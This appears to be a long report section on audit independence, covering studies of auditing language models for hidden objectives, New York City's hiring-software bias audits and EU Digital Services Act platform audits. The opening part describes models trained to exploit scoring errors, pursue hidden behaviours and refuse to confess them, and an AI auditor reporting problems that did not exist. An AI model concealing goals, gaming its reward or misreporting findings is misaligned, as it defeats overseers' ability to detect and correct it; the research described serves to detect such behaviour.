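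In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to produce whatever an automated scoring system used in its training would rate highly, including answers that exploited errors in the scoring. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

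The fourth team's failure fits the theory that auditors need more than queries, but one failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so their success does not show which mattered more.

Marks also worked on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger successor. The team built 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

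With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that did examine the internals helped less. On one group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On another, they made almost no difference, and one tool that altered the model's internal state to encourage honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

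Two differences between this experiment and the earlier game may explain why their results seem to conflict. The successful teams in 2025 had the training data, which the AI agent in the later study lacked. The teams were also human, whereas the agent often neglected useful tools, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion from what it found. A stronger model or a human specialist might do better with the same access. Still, Sheshadri and colleagues show that more access to a model does not guarantee a better audit, since the auditor also has to know how to use it.

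Queries alone can be enough to find flaws in simpler systems. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, built 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke, and planted one flaw in each of 24. In some, for example, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited every model three times, using only the predictions each model returned. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. A script written to look for those kinds of flaw found all 24.

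These models had only 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and the planted flaws were fairly large. The hiring company's ranking model might be similar if it used a short list of facts about each applicant. A model that reads whole CVs has far more possible inputs, so an auditor could not assume the same success.

The AI auditor also reported many doubtful problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. An audit firm using such a tool would need people or fixed-rule checks to review its findings. AuditBench has a similar weakness, since it counted an attempt as a success if one guess out of ten was right, and a regulator would get little help from a list of ten theories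 with nine wrong.

### What an AI trial would have to separate

Together, these studies give good reason to think that auditors report more truthfully when the auditee does not choose or pay them and someone checks their work. They do not show how much each change contributes, or whether the effect would be as large where auditors are less corrupt. Back-checks have been tested only on physical measurements. Honest examiners of a company's risk management might disagree, so a bonus for matching a second examiner could reward auditors for guessing what that person would say.

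The AI experiments tested whether an investigator could find a fault, but nobody stood to lose a client by reporting it. It is therefore unknown whether an auditor with full access and a paying client would report everything it found.

A trial could combine the two approaches by having many audit firms examine copies of a hiring tool built with several known faults. Researchers could vary at random who chose the firm, who paid it, what access it had and whether it expected a back-check. The trial would need many audit firms but not hundreds of AI companies, because every firm would audit the same system. The hardest part would be making the client convincing, because a firm that suspected a test would have good reason to audit more carefully than usual.

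## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an independent audit before using certain kinds of hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. As in Gujarat before the trial, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, but most of the problems researchers have found with the law don't come from this arrangement.

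### What the law requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that such a tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer:

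- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a manager's judgement

When an employer buys a ranking tool from a hiring-software company, the employer is responsible for the audit, not the vendor. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, because most vendors are based elsewhere. Vendors may commission audits voluntarily, and some have.

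The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish information about it and must notify applicants 10 business days before using the tool. An applicant may ask for a different process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

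The city defines an independent auditor, in Groves and colleagues' paraphrase, as a third-party expert with no financial stake in the product's success or the employer's finances. The auditor needs no accreditation or particular training. Cen and Alur point out that, under the rules, the auditor also decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The impact ratio

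The main result of each audit is a set of impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Selecting three more women would raise it to 0.80. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

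A ratio of 0.75 would generally count as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that sets the threshold at 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit therefore discloses a number and does not certify that the tool is fair. Early news reports, quoted by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing the Audits*, wrongly said that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

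Some tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, and the audit would not show this.

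Auditors disagree on how to calculate the ratio. It compares each group with the most-selected group, so it should never exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, usually because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable figures based on a handful of people, but it mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

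### Why a missing audit proves nothing

There is no public register of audits, so anyone who wants to read one has to search the employer's website. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed as an applicant might, but did not apply for any jobs.

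| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertising jobs in New York City** | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| **Not advertising jobs there at the time** | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may have sent the notice to applicants by email or post, which the law allows, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so the missing documents do not show that some 95% of employers were breaking the law.

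Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have visibly complied but not those that have failed to, because outsiders don't know how many employers the law covers.

The researchers contacted employers to check the findings, and 26 responded. Twenty-three said that the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the students had missed, so some of the gaps in the table are reports that were posted but hard to find. One employer said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

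The law's wording makes it easy for employers to claim that it does not apply to them. An employer needs an audit only if it gives the software's score more weight than any other factor, so two employers can use the same software and only one of them may need an audit. Applicants have no way of knowing how an employer weighs the score, and no formal way to challenge the employer's view of it. People who had followed the drafting told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition. In public comments on the rules, civil society groups had warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers exempt themselves.

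Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Some employers that barely look at the score would then have to pay for an audit of little value. But an outsider could tell from the vendor's product description whether a system is covered, without having to know how the employer uses it in private.

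### Audits that clients paid for and kept private

Of 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, although nine of 386 would leave nearly 98%. Either figure is surprisingly good, given that people in the auditing industry said in interviews for the companion study by Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the rule.

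Selective publication could explain the difference. Several audit providers said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law, then declined to post the results. Another employer had published a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, then took it down before the students began their search. The employer did not respond when the researchers asked about the report, and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

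An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could give evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer or to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Keeping the report private risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and only if the city finds out. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to take that risk. A law could reduce the incentive to withhold results by protecting employers from liability for what they disclose, or by setting a minimum ratio for using a tool, so that employers could no longer keep using one by hiding a bad result.

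Later evidence suggests that employers do not hide every low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues gathered all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. This and the earlier finding can both be true, because the first study measured the share of ratios that were low and the later one measured the share of audits with at least one low ratio. The reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If roughly 2% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of all reports of that length will contain one. All the low ratios in the later study came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone.

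### Whose data the auditor uses

Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 known auditors. A team of six spent hundreds of hours finding, archiving and analysing them. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Most used data from real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful result. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate. An audit based on such data can meet the requirement to publish a ratio without revealing anything about how the tool treats people.

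Real data can also mislead, because an auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. A hypothetical example shows what this can hide:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer A** | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| **Employer B** | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| **Pooled** | 340 of 1,100 | 320 of 1,100 | 0.94 |

Employer B could post the pooled result of 0.94 although its own ratio is 0.50. An employer that relies on pooled data is supposed to contribute its own records, but readers often cannot tell how much it contributed, and Gerchick and colleagues warn that it may be very little or nothing. They also found what appeared to be the same underlying results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue. The employers may have legitimately used pooled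 data, but the reports did not make this clear.

Pooling data from several employers has legitimate uses. A small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful ratio, and the combined data can reveal a fault in the tool that no single employer would notice. Publishing the employer's own ratio beside the pooled one would keep these benefits.

Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some of them, and several audits had more applicants with unknown details than with known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If *s* is the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number who applied and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

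s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that everyone of unknown sex or race belonged to that group and was rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and were selected. If another 50 people of unknown sex had applied in the earlier example, the women's rate could be as low as 22.5% (45 / 200) or as high as 47.5% (95 / 200). With the men's rate held at 40%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19, compared with the published 0.75.

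On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The team accepts that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When it assumed they were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. The true share is unknown, and reporting the ratios to two decimal places makes them look much more certain than they are.

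### What auditors said about getting the data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Several said data was missing or unreliable because the employer has the legal duty but the vendor often has the records. One auditor described getting vendors to cooperate as one of the biggest obstacles to compliance and said the firm had to be aggressive to get what it needed. Others ran into confidentiality agreements between the vendor and the employer. Requiring vendors to supply data would help, though New York City may lack the power to require this of companies based elsewhere.

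Some clients had never collected applicants' sex or ethnicity because they considered it too sensitive, and they believed that bias was impossible without this data. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess missing data, but interviewees said that this still happened, often using applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is female.

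The rules also give little guidance on which records to include. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a firm acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing so, and the study did not investigate whether anyone had. The auditor's independence matters a great deal in this choice, because readers of the published table cannot tell which records the auditor left out.

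### How independent the auditors were

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what an auditor should do. They described four kinds of service: preparing a company for an audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to reduce bias, and certifying that an audit was done properly. Two interviewees offered both audits and certification. Many said they had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Two interviewees said that preparing clients and helping them with responsible AI more broadly paid better than audits alone.

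Some audit providers thought the city's definition of independence allowed them to advise their audit clients. One argued that working closely with clients on their data led to better audits. That is plausible, since poor data caused so many of the problems, but auditors could end up reviewing their own work. Others refused to both advise and audit a client, and two of them rejected the title "auditor" for that reason. The definition covers financial stakes but does not clearly rule out advice, so a firm could comply with Local Law 144 while breaking ForHumanity's ban on selling an audit client anything else.

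In the clearest failure, some employers had their own staff do early audits, reasoning that another department counted as independent. An employee is not a third party, so these audits seem to have broken the city's rule, not just exploited a gap in it.

Auditors can also describe their results in ways that make an audit sound stronger than it is. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its own standards, even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point. The auditor may have been lenient, its clients may have kept failures private, or it may have turned away clients who were not ready, as BABL AI does.

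None of these studies compared the findings of auditors who had a conflict of interest with those of auditors who did not, so it is unknown how much the fees and side services affected the published ratios. Greater independence would not have fixed some problems. An auditor whom the city had chosen and paid would still never see a tool that the employer considered exempt, could still report 0.94 for Employer B under the city's rules, and could not make the employer publish a bad result.

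Auditor independence would matter more if the law closed those gaps, because more employers with bad results would have to publish them and so would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. Back-checks like those in Gujarat could help, but Local Law 144 does not require them.

### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the system "ineffective". DCWP had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and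 public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

The gap between one and 17 is large, but these are potential violations, and a single company may account for several. DCWP took the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on those lists had already published something, so the review could not show how many others should have.

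DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and few arrived. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working complaint process would have limited value, because applicants rarely know that an employer has used a covered tool, let alone that the tool's audit is missing or defective. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

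In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), DCWP's commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described its approach as "education-first". But the Comptroller found that DCWP had also not used the help it did have. It decided on possible violations without using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

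Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have acted without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement allowed but rarely used. DCWP's reply somewhat supports the Comptroller's view, since it cited limited resources as the reason for relying on complaints. DCWP also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

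DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. Monitoring renewals is needed because Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period. DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

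The city's approach has become more assertive in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October report in the newspaper The Chief, says his AI strategy is to enforce existing laws and strengthen the city's ability to challenge technology companies. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

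The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It leaves Local Law 144 unchanged, so employers can still decide whether their software is covered. DCWP's extra staff could check those decisions by asking employers that have published nothing which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

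## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission decides which services need an audit and publishes the list, whereas New York leaves that decision to each employer. The list covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must also publish the report, so they cannot keep a bad result private as some New York employers did.

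The audits cover duties ranging from handling reports of illegal content to labelling advertisements. The broadest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to public debate. The platform must consider how its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, contribute to those risks.

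In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and the AI chatbot ChatGPT to the list, with ChatGPT classed as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A newly listed service's first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first report should therefore be ready by about the end of 2027.

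### Who may do the audit

Article 37 contains three specific independence rules:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than 10 consecutive years.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

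ForHumanity also uses a 12-month interval, but it bans every other service to an audit client, while the DSA bans only related ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, lists advice on governance or software, staff training, content moderation and private compliance checks as examples of related services. A firm that audits the platform's accounts remains eligible, so it could lose more than the DSA audit fee if it offends the platform. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the digital services acts first risk assessments* reported that many of the first auditors already had relationships with the platforms, which does not in itself break the rules.

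No public body has to approve the auditor. The platform checks that its chosen firm meets the conditions, and the next year's auditor checks whether the platform complied with Article 37. If the same firm does both audits, it has to explain how it stayed objective. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that only four of the first 19 reports included Article 37. Leaving out the whole article is hard to justify because, although there was no earlier audit to examine, auditors were also supposed to assess how well the platform cooperated with the current one.

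### How the auditor reaches an opinion

The Commission's regulation requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the accountants' two levels. The work has four main steps:

1. The platform describes its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must also give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and systems, including test environments.
2. For each duty, the auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. This depends on how likely a breach is, how likely the platform's controls are to miss an error, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too.
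3. The auditor sets the criteria, tests the controls and analyses the evidence on each duty. Further tests, including tests of algorithms, are compulsory only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary.
4. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty. "Positive" means that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means that it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about its benchmarks. "Negative" means that it did not comply.

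The overall opinion uses the same three labels, and a single negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that fails one duty out of 80 therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance gives no conclusion and must explain why.

Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report". It must either carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify its refusal and describe what it will do instead.

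### What the reports concluded

Three of the world's largest accountancy firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG sells audits within the system it is judging, but its counts come from published reports.

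| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Services audited** | 19 | 23 |
| **Overall opinion negative** | 16 | 19 |
| **Overall opinion positive with comments** | 1 | 1 |
| **Overall opinion positive** | 0 | 1 |
| **No overall opinion** | 2 | 2 |
| **Conclusions on single duties: positive** | 72% | 79% |
| **Positive with comments** | 17% | 15% |
| **Negative** | 11% | 6% |

Some of the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is probably progress. But these percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform's record can look better if its auditor reaches no conclusion on the hardest questions. Four of the services were also new in 2025, and X had replaced a critical auditor with one that gave it no negative conclusions.

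Wikipedia, by contrast, went from being the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 to having the highest share of them in 2025. The change may look larger than it was because Wikipedia's auditor had judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each judgement to every duty within the article.

The second round varied widely by duty:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
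|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided, and how to contest it** | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| **Assess systemic risks** | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| **Reduce systemic risks** | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| **Protect minors** | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| **Explain the main factors behind recommendations** | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| **Offer recommendations without profiling** | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

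An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform sent a notice on time and whether the notice mentioned the right to complain. Deciding whether a platform has done enough about a risk to public debate takes much more judgement, and auditors preferred to comment on such duties.

A third round of audits was under way at the start of December 2026, though some platforms had not yet published their reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and judged the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

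### Whose reading of the law counts

The Act requires platforms to decide users' complaints in a "timely" way but does not define the term. Facebook set itself a limit of 72 hours. Holznagel read most of the first audit reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and found that EY, Facebook's auditor, generally copied the text of each duty into the report as the audit criterion, adding Facebook's own definition if there was one. Holznagel found no case where EY gave its own interpretation of the law or objected to a definition. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation.

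Other platforms chose different limits. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* reports that platforms interpreted the same terms differently, so some benchmarks varied significantly. A platform that decided complaints in four days could fail its own 72-hour limit, while one that took nine days could meet its ten-day limit. Readers therefore cannot rank platforms by the number of positive conclusions in their audits.

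Holznagel argues that auditors must assess platforms against the Act itself, since otherwise the audit shows only that a company follows its own reading of the law. The Commission's regulation gives auditors more justification for relying on a platform's benchmarks than Holznagel allows. It directs them to base their criteria on those benchmarks, and its preamble adds that a platform that meets a questionable benchmark should be assessed as "positive with comments". But the regulation also requires auditors to judge whether measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which they cannot determine from a company's own benchmark.

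*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reviews what all 19 first-round reports concluded about systemic risk. Auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. The Act requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do an assessment, instead of saying whether a particular feature had needed one.

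Publishing the platforms' benchmarks is still useful. From the Facebook report, Holznagel points out, readers can now learn that a user has to break the rules seven times in a year before Facebook restricts the account, and then only for 24 hours. A regulator or campaign group that considers this too lenient can challenge that specific rule.

### How closely auditors looked at the algorithms

EY wrote in its report on YouTube that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's report on LinkedIn contained similar statements, and Holznagel calls this a white flag.

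EY did inspect documents and code to check that the main factors in YouTube's recommendations matched the company's public explanation. This is good evidence that the explanation is accurate, but it does not show whether the recommendations lead teenagers to harmful videos. There were also no negative conclusions on recommender systems in 2025, but the two duties in the table are to explain the system and to offer an alternative to profiling. A platform could do both and still recommend harmful material.

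Auditors also seem to have done little testing as ordinary users. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep profiling off after users turned it off. An auditor with a phone and a test account could have checked this, but EY did not mention the problem. FTI was somewhat more inventive and, for example, applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions to judge whether they were in plain language.

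Researchers who study the audits are similarly limited, because they mostly have to rely on what auditors chose to describe. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified the platforms' published figures. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) analysed about 180 pages of the non-confidential versions of reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Platforms may remove sensitive information before publication, but regulators receive the full text. A public description of a test may therefore lack detail because the test was superficial, because the platform redacted information, or because the auditor wrote vaguely. Albert notes that researchers have consistently found the auditors' methods and evidence hard to determine.

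### Duties that auditors left without a conclusion

The largest gaps in the reports are conclusions the auditors did not give, rather than redacted text. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the Commission was investigating the companies. These duties covered systemic risk, the protection of minors and researchers' access to data.

The auditors were following a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

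Holznagel considers these gaps illegitimate. Someone else might always know more than the auditor, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The regulation allows an auditor to withhold a conclusion when it cannot obtain reasonable assurance, so the dispute is about whether an open investigation prevents this. FTI's work suggests that it need not, because FTI reached conclusions on X's risk duties while the Commission was investigating them. The regulation also treats outside signs of risk as a reason to gather more evidence, and an investigation is a strong sign. An auditor still worried about contradicting the Commission could publish its tests and findings and withhold only the final conclusion.

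Auditors disagreed on what these gaps mean for the overall opinion. In 2025, EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because of the number of investigations. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although it had not reached a negative conclusion on any single duty. Under the regulation, only a negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

### How X replaced its auditor

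FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks in a separate document but never provided it. X's policy was to leave some borderline posts online but show them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard, without also considering whether leaving the posts up created risks.

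X declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. In its implementation report, X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

Albert takes this as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. X may have had other reasons, and other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits, only AliExpress had also switched auditors. Pornhub appears to have kept FTI after a negative conclusion, so auditors do not always lose the clients they criticise.

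The Act bars a platform from keeping the same auditor for more than 10 years, but it doesn't stop the platform from dropping an auditor after one critical report. A fixed term of several years would prevent early dismissal, but it would also give the platform more reason to choose a lenient firm at the start. The Gujarat trial avoided both problems by assigning the auditors.

### Comparing the auditors with the Commission

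The obvious test of these audits is whether the Commission later agrees with them. So far the auditors' silence has made that difficult.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. One breach was that X's public database of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. The Commission had been investigating since 2023, so BDO's policy of silence would have covered this duty. Its report, published a week or two before the fine, therefore gave readers no warning of the breach. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to fix the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is contesting the fine in court with US government support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, so the finding may not stand.

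AliExpress, an online marketplace, is a similar case. In 2024 KPMG withheld its conclusions on the company's systemic risk duties because of an open investigation. In 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, one of the risks those duties cover. In both cases the auditor withheld a conclusion rather than giving a wrong one.

FTI's negative conclusions on X's risk duties would allow a real comparison with the Commission's findings, but the Commission was still investigating those duties when it issued the 2025 fine.

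Even a clear disagreement between an auditor and the Commission would not prove that the auditor had made a mistake. An audit covers about a year, starting where the previous one ended, while a Commission investigation can cover a longer period and include faults that the platform has since corrected. The auditor may use the platform's benchmarks and disregard deviations too small to affect the conclusion. The Commission interprets the law itself, may have evidence from other sources, and has to defend its decision in court.

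A rougher comparison is between the audits and the Commission's priorities. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information. KPMG found that these most often concerned systemic risk, followed by recommender systems. Auditors gave few or no negative conclusions on those subjects in the second round. The Commission can request information without finding fault, but the audits seem to have been least informative about the subjects it asked about most.

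### The case for the auditors and platforms

Auditors and platforms can fairly reply that they had to apply a new law with many undefined terms. KPMG notes that platforms had little time to prepare for the first round and were still building their internal controls. As a result, auditors often had to examine individual cases instead of relying on those controls. KPMG also attributes the many comments on systemic risk to the broad wording of the duties, and says more guidance is needed.

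Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says* that a Commission official called the first round by and large a success and said many companies were already correcting problems. The first round also gave later ones a baseline. For instance, the share of negative conclusions on how platforms process reports of illegal content fell from 36% in the first round to 14% a year later. But KPMG warns that there is still little evidence that platforms' quick fixes to their reporting systems will last.

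The lack of definitions was a good reason for cautious conclusions in 2024, but it does not explain why auditors failed to try out features such as Facebook's profiling option. It also becomes a weaker reason as more guidance is published. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users to state their own age is not enough and high-risk content requires age verification. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their child protection against these guidelines. Auditors can use them too, so they no longer have to depend on each platform's idea of what is appropriate.

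Most other systemic risks have no comparable benchmark. Holznagel suggests that the Commission could support voluntary audit standards, revise its own regulation or investigate platforms whose audits are inadequate. The Commission could consider such changes in its evaluation of the whole Act. It began collecting evidence for that evaluation in December 2026, as announced in its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

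## Cases in which an audit's independence was disputed

In 2020, the hiring-software companies HireVue and pymetrics each commissioned an audit, though no law required it, and critics questioned the value of the favourable results. A more serious dispute began in March 2026, when an anonymous writer accused Delve, which sells compliance software, of drafting conclusions that supposedly independent auditors then signed.

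### HireVue and ORCAA

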